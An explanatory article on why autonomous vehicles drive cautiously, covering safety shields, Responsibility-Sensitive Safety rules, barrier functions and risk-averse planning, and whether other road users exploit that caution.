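# Cautious self-driving cars: safety shields, conservative driving policies, and whether other road users exploit them

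## Why self-driving cars are cautious, and what would count as exploiting them

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle (AV), drives without a human controlling it. The most familiar AVs are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The Californian operator Waymo claims more than 200 million miles of such driving in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Engineers program or train these cars to be cautious, so they keep their distance, brake early and give way when in doubt. Other road users can notice this caution, but it is hard to establish whether they take advantage of it, because people push in front of human drivers too.

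A single junction illustrates most of the question. An AV is travelling along a main road at 50 km/h with right of way, and a human driver at a stop sign on a side street wants to pull out. He would probably wait for a car driven by a human, who might brake late or refuse to brake. If he is sure that the AV will brake, waiting only delays him.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of four modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. At the junction, the list contains one car, standing still at the stop line. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, and might give a high chance that the car stays put and a low chance that it pulls out. Planning determines what the AV will do in response. Control converts the planned path into steering, throttle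 and brake commands.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) divides planning into three layers. Route planning picks the streets, behavioural planning makes decisions such as cruising, stopping or changing lane, and local planning draws the exact path. Whether to slow for the car in the side street is a behavioural decision. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the planner works from the predicted paths of other road users, the AV's own position and a map. It can't observe the waiting driver's intentions directly. When the predictions are uncertain, the plan has to allow for several possible outcomes, and slowing down usually allows for the most. Researchers call the rule that turns what the car perceives into a driving action its policy, whether engineers wrote that rule or a model learned it.

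Newer systems separate these functions less sharply. "End-to-end" designs train the modules jointly, so what one learns can affect the others. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in which a single component both predicts other people's behaviour and generates the car's own trajectory. The model still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory, so all four functions remain even where they no longer have separate modules.

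### Where the caution sits

Engineers can add caution after the planning step with a safety shield, or safety filter. This independent component checks each action the planner proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Waymo describes its validation layer in these terms, as a "hard backstop" that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. If the planner proposed holding 50 km/h at the junction, a shield would allow it while the other car stayed behind its line, but would brake if that car rolled forward.

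Caution can also come from the criterion a planner uses to rank its options. Suppose that easing off at the junction always delays the AV by two seconds. Holding speed causes no delay 99 times in 100, but once in 100 it ends in an emergency stop, which the designers score as 100 seconds of delay. On this scoring, holding speed averages one second of delay, so a planner that minimises average delay holds speed. A planner that considers only the worst 5% of outcomes eases off, because holding speed averages 20 seconds of delay in those cases. This is conservative action selection, in which the planner itself ranks the cautious action highest and nothing overrides it. If the planner gives bad outcomes enough weight, it rates every available action as too risky, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

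The assumptions about other people may matter more than either. Suppose an AV makes the worst-case assumption that a driver waiting in a side street may pull out at any instant. It must then be able to stop before the point where their paths cross. A car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared can stop within *d* metres only if its speed is no more than √(2*ad*). United Nations rules for automated lane keeping class braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. If the AV brakes at that level, it can do at most 36 km/h when it is ten metres from the crossing point, and 18 km/h at two and a half metres, even ignoring reaction time. It would therefore have to crawl past every side street where a driver was waiting.

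Even driving very slowly would not make an AV completely safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. A car boxed in by others has no such action, they point out, because any of those cars could swerve into it. The three, who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a weaker standard: the AV should never cause an accident, and should be careful enough to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. They also wanted an "agile" policy because, they argued, overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic.

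IEEE, the engineers' association, has tried to standardise what counts as reasonable. Its overview of standard 2846 (IEEE, 2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard names the quantities that need a bound, such as how hard another vehicle may brake and how slowly its driver may respond. In one of its scenarios, which closely resembles the junction here, the law gives somebody right of way, and other road users may violate it or give it up. IEEE approved a guide to applying the assumptions in 2024 and an amendment in 2025.

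*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists six rules from Mobileye's model. The third is "Right-of-way is given, not taken," so the AV brakes if a human driver pulls out when the AV has right of way. A responsible rule could hardly do otherwise, but it is also exactly the rule a pushy driver would want the AV to follow. The sixth rule limits the AV's caution by requiring it not to wait forever for a perfect gap when changing lanes.

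### Why developers lean towards caution

The robotaxi company Cruise is the standard cautionary example. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023). General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's staff, according to Fortune (2024). General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

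The crash was not the only factor in Cruise's closure. The regulator also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied, and when General Motors pulled out it cited the time and money needed and a competitive market, as ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* recounts. Cruise said the car dragged the woman because it had detected a collision and was trying to pull over "to avoid further safety issues". Pulling over is cautious in most crashes, but it was harmful in this one.

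Regulators can act before anyone is injured. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, within a week of two incidents. In one, three driverless cars entered a construction zone; in the other, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended commercial freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

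Liability also gives companies a reason to be cautious. Greenberg Traurig's law firm advisory *Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that, with no human driver to blame, an injured person may seek damages from the manufacturer, the software developer or the fleet operator. The United States has no federal statute that divides the blame among them. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* says the British act of that name creates an "authorised self-driving entity" and makes it responsible for the way the vehicle drives. Unlike a taxi driver's bad decision at the junction, a robotaxi's comes from software that its company runs in every other car it owns.

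Wan and colleagues hypothesise that developers will make behavioural planning as conservative as they can because a single fatal crash has such severe consequences. This is plausible, but developers also have a reason to avoid some kinds of cautious stop. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance to AV companies, and Greenberg Traurig gives blocking an intersection as an example of what can lead to one. An AV that stops halfway across an intersection out of caution can therefore be breaking the law.

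*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that aggressive drivers also want aggressive cars when they are passengers. Fifteen students drove a simulated 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four driving styles: their own (disguised), another participant's, one that the researchers had made aggressive and one that they had made defensive. The researchers scored defensiveness from measures such as distance to the car ahead and speed through a turn.

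Nine of the fifteen participants preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles were more defensive than the participants' own driving (p = .0121). On each task, between 46% and 67% of participants failed to identify their own style, but at least 80% preferred the style they believed was theirs.

This result is useful as history, and developers could fairly read it as a reason to build gentle cars, but it is small. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, one of which was a left turn at a junction, and on another task the average preference was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The test pooled about sixty choices from fifteen people, so it probably overstates the amount of independent evidence. The simulator gave no sense of motion, and nobody asked the participants how they would feel about a defensive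 car after three drivers in a row had cut in front of it.

### Four things that get called bullying

In the stop sign example, the driver takes priority by pulling out when the AV has right of way and is too close, which makes the AV brake. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses "bullying" to mean this kind of behavior, forcing a self-driving car to yield when it should have gone first. A pedestrian who steps out against the signal does the same thing.

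Taking a smaller gap is milder and more a matter of degree. A driver might pull out six seconds ahead of a human-driven car but five seconds ahead of an AV. Traffic engineers study this behaviour as gap acceptance. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) examines the same question for cut-ins, where a vehicle changes lane into the space directly in front of another. The driver need not break any rule, and a one-second shift may be noticeable only to a researcher comparing several hundred recordings.

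Griefing means obstructing the car for amusement rather than to travel faster, for example by standing in the junction to watch it stop, or stepping off the kerb and back again for a friend's camera. A remedy that works by making pushy drivers lose time may therefore do nothing to prevent it.

A deliberate attacker wants the AV, or the service behind it, to fail. Wan and colleagues coined the term "semantic denial of service" for one version of this attack, in which somebody arranges ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bikes beside the road, so that the car's own decision rules make it stop or abandon its route. They exclude cases where a box is directly in the car's path, because stopping is then the correct decision. Boxes left out for collection could cause the same mistaken stop by accident, which would be an ordinary reliability problem. An attacker can cause it repeatedly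 and in the worst place, such as outside a fire station. The attackers they imagine include rival companies and people who want to jam a city's traffic.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a hundred videos of teenagers teasing robotaxis would not show that commuters take smaller gaps, and a laboratory attack with cardboard boxes would not show how often people try it.

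### Exploitation and reasonable adjustment

Suppose the driver at the stop sign has learned from a month of watching AVs that they detect him, hold a steady speed and never accelerate to close a gap. He now pulls out five seconds ahead of an AV instead of six, and it does not need to brake. He has changed his behaviour because the AV is predictable, and nobody has lost anything. Calling this bullying would be odd, because people adjust to learner drivers, buses and heavy lorries all the time. Researchers use the neutral term behavioural adaptation for any such change, whatever the motive.

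A road user exploits an AV when he gains at its expense by relying on its caution, for example by taking a gap so short that the AV must brake, knowing that it will. Where exploitation begins is partly a matter of judgment, and motives make it harder to decide. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) notes that people stuck behind an overly cautious AV might drive aggressively. An angry overtake is a drawback of the AV's caution, but the driver isn't trying to gain from that caution.

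### What the evidence has to show

To show that people exploit cautious AVs, a study first needs to compare how people treat AVs and human-driven cars. Drivers pull out in front of each other every day, so a count of how often they do it to AVs means little without the same count for human-driven cars on the same roads.

"On the same roads" matters because a difference in traffic conditions can look like exploitation. Suppose drivers at the junction accept four-second gaps at rush hour and six-second gaps at midday, no matter what is coming. If three quarters of the AVs they meet come at rush hour, but only a quarter of the human-driven cars do, the average accepted gap is 4.5 seconds in front of AVs and 5.5 in front of human-driven cars. Drivers would appear to be exploiting AVs even though none of them treats AVs differently. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following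 Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, addresses a version of this problem. When automated trucks become more common, drivers' following distances can change because people follow differently, or merely because they are following different vehicles, and the study separates these two effects.

Other road users must also know that the car is an AV. Otherwise they may be reacting only to its low speed or the large gap in front of it, as they would with a nervous human driver. That might still disadvantage the AV, but not because of what people believe about self-driving cars.

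The effect also has to depend on the AV's caution. People may act differently around AVs out of curiosity or distrust, or because the sensors on the roof look strange. The clearest test is to change the AV's driving policy but not its appearance. If drivers at the junction stop pulling out once the AV sometimes doesn't brake early, its caution was the cause. Researchers also have to measure some harm, whether lost time, hard braking, blocked traffic or collisions. If drivers accept smaller gaps in front of the AV with no such effect on it, they are adapting to the AV rather than exploiting it.

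Few studies do all of this, and even a good experiment by Cooper and colleagues falls short. Online participants steered a car towards a one-lane bridge while a virtual self-driving car approached from the other end, and they earned more the sooner they got across. Some participants met a car that always backed off, while others met one that retaliated in the next round. The experiment varied the car's caution directly and recorded when it lost its turn. But no group faced a car with a human driver, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have taken a timid human driver's turn just as readily.

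## Safety shields: how they work and what their proofs promise

A safety shield gives the planner a set of permitted actions for every state, meaning every combination of speeds, positions and other facts the car tracks. At 50 km/h, forty metres from a junction where another driver is waiting, the car might be allowed to hold speed, ease off or brake. Twenty metres from a car that has just pulled out, it might only be allowed to brake. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines the shield as a function from states to sets of actions, and requires it to leave the planner's choice alone whenever that choice is in the set.

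Shields are attractive because engineers can prove things about them. A typical proof shows that the AV will never cause a collision as long as other road users stay within stated limits. That guarantee would also be useful to a driver deciding whether to pull out in front of an AV.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A pre-emptive shield gives the planner a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield, the kind described in the previous section, replaces an unsafe choice afterwards with an action determined by a rule the designers set. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions using a fixed action such as braking, or the least risky action available. Alshiekh and colleagues instead let the planner rank actions, and the shield picks the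 highest-ranked safe one. The rule affects how predictable the car is. If braking and changing lane are both safe, an AV whose fixed fallback is braking will brake every time, and regular drivers on the route can learn to expect it.

### Building a shield as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield in advance by treating the task as a game between the system and its surroundings. They start from a safety specification, a rule of the form "something bad never happens", written in a logical notation for sequences of events. They also need an abstraction, a coarse model of everything the surroundings might do, which has a finite number of states and does not include how likely each event is.

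In each turn of the game, the surroundings move and then the system picks an action. The computer looks for the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid the bad event forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game inside this region.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a lane is divided into ten-metre cells and the AV travels at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per turn. Each turn it may change its speed by one, and then it moves that many cells. A vehicle has stalled in the lane ahead. If the AV has a speed of 3 and only two free cells in front of it, it can't avoid a crash. Even if it slows to 2, it uses up both cells, and on the next turn it can only slow to 1, which takes it into the stalled vehicle. The computer finds such states by working backwards. It first removes every state in which all actions lead to an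 immediate crash. It then removes every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to a state it has already removed, and repeats this step until it finds no more to remove.

At speed 3, the process removes all states with fewer than three free cells. With three to five free cells, the AV may only brake. With six, it may also hold its speed, because it will still have three cells left. The shield therefore acts well before anything looks like an emergency. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

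Their worked example is a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. It holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill it.

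Suppose another driver can pull into the AV's lane and stall there. If the abstraction lets him enter any cell, including the one directly in front of the AV, no state with a speed of 2 or 3 is safe and the AV must crawl at 1 forever. If the designers assume that he will never enter with fewer than three free cells between them, the AV can travel at 3. But a driver who enters with three, four or five free cells then leaves the AV only one permitted action, and a pushy driver who knows the assumption knows how late he can cut in.

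Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available and that the system never breaks the specification as long as its surroundings behave as the abstraction describes. The proofs don't cover surroundings that behave differently. In the game, such behaviour counts as a win for the system, since the system only has to work in surroundings that match the abstraction.

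They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that every action it blocks has a non-zero chance of ending in a violation in at least one version of the surroundings consistent with the abstraction. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the shield ignores how large that chance is. It blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation just as it blocks one with a one-in-two chance.

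### Shields that accept some risk

Probabilistic shields take account of likelihood. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the AV takes that action now and behaves as safely as it can afterwards. For a state *s* and an action *a*, this is

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × (lowest achievable probability of harm from *s′*),

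where the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The shield permits every action whose risk is at or below a threshold, and if no action qualifies it permits only the least risky. One configuration they print looks 15 steps ahead and sets the threshold at 5%.

Suppose that drivers who sit still behind the stop line at the junction pull out in front of the AV 5% of the time, and that one in ten of these pull-outs causes a crash if the AV holds its speed. Holding speed then has a crash risk of 0.5%, which a shield with a 1% threshold permits. If the waiting driver lets his car roll forward half a metre, and drivers who do that pull out 40% of the time, the risk rises to 4% and the shield blocks holding speed. He has slowed the AV without entering its lane or committing to pull out. A shield that assumed the worst at every stop line would have slowed the AV anyway, so he would have gained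 nothing by rolling forward. The probabilistic shield lets the AV drive faster past most waiting drivers, but a driver can slow it by bluffing.

Brorholt and colleagues point out that because the threshold applies separately to each decision, a shield of this kind does not account for the risk that the system has already run. An AV that accepted a full 1% risk at each of 100 junctions would have a 63% chance of at least one crash. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the system a violation budget for the whole run. The shield permits a choice only if the expected budget at the next step, under the worst probabilities consistent with the data, is no larger than the current budget. An AV that uses up its budget early in a trip would have to drive with extra caution for the rest of it.

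Both of these 2026 papers address where the probabilities come from. Designers rarely know the true chance that a waiting driver will pull out, so they estimate a range from observations. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% in an application that tolerates 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

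More data narrows the range. If drivers at the stop line pulled out in 5% of 100 observed encounters, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate at no more than about 18.6%, with 95% confidence. If a driver pulling out leads to a crash one time in ten, the risk of holding speed could be almost 1.9%, so a robust shield with a 1% threshold blocks holding speed. After 1,000 encounters with the same observed rate, the upper limit on the rate falls to 9.3% and the limit on the crash risk to 0.93%, so the shield permits it. Brorholt and colleagues build shields that loosen in this way while the system is learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their robust shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under the worst probabilities in the range. They also report that shields built on single best estimates can violate the safety requirement.

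However, Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment, in which the unknown probabilities stay fixed while the system estimates them. This assumption fails if drivers learn that an AV always yields and begin to pull out more often. A shield based on last year's observations then understates the risk. If engineers update it, the shield tightens and the AV yields in more situations, which may encourage more drivers to pull out. Neither proof rules out this spiral, because neither model includes people who change their behaviour in response to the shield.

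### Barrier functions and reachable sets

Positions and speeds vary continuously, and control engineers have tools that avoid dividing the road into cells. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) lists control barrier functions and reachability analysis among shielding mechanisms.

A control barrier function *h* measures how much safety margin the car has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The shield permits only actions that satisfy

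d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer picks. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what remains, so it can approach zero without going below it. If the planner proposes an acceleration that breaks the inequality, the shield usually substitutes the nearest one that satisfies it.

In this example, the margin *h* is the gap to the car in front minus the distance the AV travels in two seconds, and γ is 0.25 per second. When both cars are doing 20 m/s, the inequality limits the AV's acceleration to *h*/8. With a gap of 50 metres, the margin is 10 metres and the AV may accelerate at up to 1.25 m/s². At 40 metres, it may not accelerate at all. If another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 8 metres, the margin drops to minus 32 metres and the AV must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to a car that starts with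 a margin of zero or more. Obeying the inequality still brings the AV back towards the safe set, halving the shortfall about every 2.8 seconds, if the brakes are strong enough.

If the car in front stopped instantly, this simple margin would require braking at about 10 m/s², more than many road surfaces allow. A function is a valid barrier only if there is always an available action that satisfies the inequality, and finding such a function is the hard part of the method.

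Reachability analysis builds the car's physical limits in from the start. For each state *x*, engineers compute a value *V*(*x*), the smallest clearance that the AV would ever have from then on if it drove as well as possible while the other driver did the worst thing within his limits. The AV can stay safe from every state where *V* is zero or more. At the edge of that set, where *V* = 0, the condition is

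max over the AV's actions, min over the other driver's actions, of d*V*/d*t* ≥ 0.

In words, the AV has at least one action that stops the clearance from falling, whatever the other driver does.

Hu and colleagues use this method in a highway example. The state consists of the two cars' relative position, their relative speed and each car's position across the road. A state counts as a failure if the cars are less than 5.5 metres apart lengthwise and less than 2 metres apart sideways, or if the AV has left the road. The shield overrides the planner when some action by the other driver could take the next state out of the safe set. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of people involved, which limits the method's use in a crowded street.

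In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement. They use recorded data to estimate a set of states inside which the system can remain for the next *N* steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They acknowledge that when engineers keep updating the set from the same data, the proof no longer certifies the result without a further check.

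### The following-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye model from the previous section, avoids most of this computation by giving formulas for the edge of the safe set. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response" that is safe to carry out as long as it starts while the condition holds. When the rule is used as a shield, the ordinary driving system stays in control until the condition fails. A simpler controller then executes the proper response and hands back control once the condition holds again by some margin.

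For two cars travelling in the same direction, the condition is a minimum gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive it by supposing that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car first accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, fairly gently. The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*).

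Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *r* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is the minimum braking it applies afterwards, and *B* is the maximum braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² in the meantime, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². Its designers expect the front car to brake at no more than 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10 metres at its initial speed plus 0.25 metres from accelerating, and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 40.4 metres, or two seconds of travel at the initial speed. If the rear car instead brakes at no less than 6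 m/s², it needs 36.75 metres to stop after the response time, and the minimum gap falls to 22.0 metres.

The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front divides time into safe stretches, when the gap is long enough, and dangerous ones, when it is too short. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes too short, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to carry out its response. It brakes until the gap is long enough again or it has stopped, and once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is too short. Every dangerous stretch therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*.

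Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the values involves a trade-off. A very large *B* covers almost everything that could happen, but in the limit the AV must treat each car ahead as stationary, and traffic can't flow normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values. IEEE standard 2846 takes a similar approach with its test of reasonably foreseeable behaviour.

### What a cut-in costs

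We can use the same numbers to work out how a simple kind of exploitation affects an AV. Suppose an AV is doing 20 m/s when another car at the same speed moves into its lane 8 metres ahead. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is to blame. If a car drifts towards an AV beside it, that car must stop drifting, and the AV need not move aside. But if the other driver doesn't stop, a further rule requires the AV to make an evasive manoeuvre when it can avoid a crash without causing another. The manoeuvre must also end in a safe state. The AV therefore brakes even though it is not to blame.

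If the car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², it has to brake for about 1.4 seconds. This slows it from 72 to about 52 km/h, at which speed the 12-metre gap is just long enough. It can speed up again as the gap widens. When it is back at 72 km/h (20 m/s), it is 40.4 metres behind the intruder and about 32 metres, or 1.6 seconds, behind where it would have been. The table shows how the loss depends on the assumed braking.

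| AV's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest expected braking | Minimum gap at 20 m/s | Loss after a cut-in at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 14.0 m, 0.7 s |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 24.0 m, 1.2 s |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 32.4 m, 1.6 s |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 65.4 m | 57.4 m, 2.9 s |

These losses are small. One cut-in every minute would reduce the AV's average speed by about 3% in the third case. The sudden braking may bother passengers more than the delay does, and drivers behind the AV must react to it too. A long gap may also attract the next cut-in, though traffic recordings are needed to show how close drivers really cut in. Even so, each cut-in sets the AV back by at most the difference between the gap it needs and the gap it gets.

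### Why a junction is worse

No formula limits how long the AV has to wait at a junction. If cars pass at random on the main road, at an average rate of *q* per second, and the AV needs a gap of *g* seconds to join, a standard result in traffic theory gives its average wait as (e^(*qg*) − *qg* − 1)/*q* seconds. With 600 cars an hour, an AV that needs a six-second gap waits about 4 seconds on average, and one that needs twelve seconds waits about 26. With 1,200 cars an hour, the waits are about 13 seconds and two and a half minutes, so doubling the gap makes the wait about eleven times as long.

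Those are averages for traffic that takes no notice of the AV, and on a bad day the wait could be far longer. If people respond to the car, it could last indefinitely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a car to stop for pedestrians who step out while it is still a safe distance away, even where the car has priority. An AV already stopped at a crossing poses little danger to anyone who steps out, so each new pedestrian can enter at a safe distance. A steady stream of people crossing against the signal could hold it there for as long as they kept coming. Each pedestrian might delay the AV by only a few seconds, much as a driver who cuts in does, but on the open road the AV keeps moving between cut-ins, while at the crossing it stays stopped.

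### Who controls a car at the edge of its safe set?

These examples suggest that whoever can bring the car to the edge of its safe set decides what it does next. The shield permits fewer actions as the car nears that edge, until only one is left. Other people can bring the car closer to the edge by moving, because the state includes their positions.

The premises are well supported. Hu and colleagues' shield overrides the planner because of something the other driver could do, whether or not he intends to do it, and they model his position and speed as part of the state. RSS strengthens the argument further because it calculates a separate limit on the AV's acceleration for each nearby road user, then applies the lowest. An extra person near the car can therefore tighten the limit but never relax it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this structure deliberately. They explain that if the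 rules also required a car to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, the AV could face contradictory demands and would have to consider all the vehicles together.

The conclusion is too strong, though, because the AV sometimes has more than one action available at the edge of the safe set. If the next lane is empty, it may be able to move over as well as brake, so the intruder limits its options but doesn't determine which one it takes. His influence also ends once the gap is long enough again. And he has to reach the edge without crossing it. In the invented game, a driver who enters with three free cells makes the AV brake, but one who enters with two causes a crash. He would have to judge the AV's speed and braking quite well, and few people would try that to gain two seconds.

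RSS's rules about blame also restrict the other driver, so the AV doesn't have to crawl past every side street with a driver waiting in it, as it would under a pure worst-case assumption. A car on the priority road may drive normally as long as the waiting driver could still stop short of its path, even if he set off and braked only after his response time. For a stationary driver with a response time of one second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², this means staying at least 1.5 metres back from that path. If he rolls closer, the duty to brake falls on him.

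*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a similar step in reachability methods. Designers of these methods calculate where other road users might go, but leave out behaviour that would make the other party solely responsible for an accident. The methods then guarantee that the car will not cause a collision within the next second or two. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively.

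These rules protect the AV from people who only threaten to pull out, but do little against people who actually do it. Once a driver has pulled out, the AV must brake if it has room to stop, because right of way is "given, not taken". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues even want a car without priority to be able to merge as long as the other car can stop in time, because that is "crucial in dense traffic". They are right that city traffic depends on this, and it is hard to see how a rule could allow it for an ordinary driver and forbid it for a pushy one. The rules also permit assertive driving without requiring it, so the shield will not intervene if a cautious planner eases off at every stop line.

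Assuming that other road users behave in reasonably foreseeable ways also limits exploitation. The AV doesn't plan for the most extreme acts, so it won't slow down merely because a nearby driver might swerve across three lanes. However, the safety proof doesn't cover a driver who does. As more drivers push in front of AVs, pushing in becomes more foreseeable, and standards that limit the worst case to observed behaviour may eventually have to include it.

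### A proof of safety is not a proof of progress

A parked car satisfies every rule so far. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety specification as one that, if violated, is violated within a finite time. "The car never crashes" is such a specification. "The car eventually gets through the junction" is what computer scientists call a liveness property, and no finite wait violates it because the car might still go. The RSS proof illustrates the difference. After the car has stopped, the argument resumes when it next starts to drive, and a car that never does so still meets the safety requirement because it hits nobody.

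Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a robot whose shield interferes as little as possible may get stuck and never finish its task, or may oscillate at the edge of the safe space. Their shield steps in earlier. If it cannot verify that the policy is safe for the next several steps, it simulates what would happen with the shield active and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. In simple grid worlds, even a short look ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path. Their argument that the method finds the best shielded behaviour assumes that the environment stays the same, which is not true of roads with other users. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to protect progress as well as safety.

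Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to driving. An ordinary planner plans an efficient path without accounting for the shield, so the shield keeps overriding it and the car ends up following a much worse path than the one planned. Training can make this worse. In one of the set-ups that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the learner gets the reward earned by the shield's replacement action, so training doesn't discourage it from proposing unsafe actions.

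The SHARP planner accounts for the shield when it plans. It models the other driver as exponentially more likely to take actions that serve their goal than actions that don't. As the driver acts, the planner updates its estimates of that goal, such as which lane the driver wants, and of how well the model fits the driver. It then considers a small tree of likely futures, works out which of them would trigger the shield, and picks the plan with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the shield's emergency manoeuvres. The shield stays active, so the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the predictions being right.

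When an AV overtakes a distracted driver on a highway, an ordinary planner could steer it alongside, leaving the shield to brake hard if the driver drifts towards it. The SHARP planner accounts for this possibility in advance and searches for a way past that is less likely to need the brakes. Hu and colleagues tested it in simulation, with human trajectories from a public Waymo dataset, and report an average improvement in planning performance of at least 16% over a planner that used the same predictions but didn't account for the shield.

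The result is good evidence that an AV can be just as safe with fewer emergency manoeuvres. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because the human drivers in the test followed paths recorded in advance and so could not learn what makes the AV brake and try it again. In the highway example, the driver model includes drivers who want to cruise in one lane or the other, but not drivers who want the AV to give way. Against such a driver, planning ahead could help either the AV or the driver. The AV might position itself so that the driver cannot cut in, or it might predict the cut-in and drop back before the driver moves.

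## Conservative action selection: how a planner is made to prefer low risk

A shield checks a decision that the planner has already made. Engineers can also build caution into the decision itself, most simply by changing how heavily the planner weighs safety against speed. Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, give each vehicle an aggressiveness level κ between 0 and 1, and the vehicle minimises

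(1 − κ) × safety cost + κ × efficiency cost.

A low κ produces a slow, careful car. Every vehicle in the study's model is an AV, so the study can't show how human drivers would respond to such a car. With a single weight, the planner also compares options using one predicted cost for each, however widely the real outcome might vary. Other methods consider the range of outcomes and give the bad ones extra weight.

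### Averaging the worst outcomes

At the junction, suppose the AV can either slow down and let the waiting driver out, which delays it by 6 seconds, or go. Going causes no delay if he stays put, but if he pulls out, the AV has to make an emergency stop, which its designers count as a 60-second delay. Call the chance that he pulls out *p*. A risk-neutral planner, which minimises the average delay, compares 60*p* with 6 and goes unless *p* exceeds 10%.

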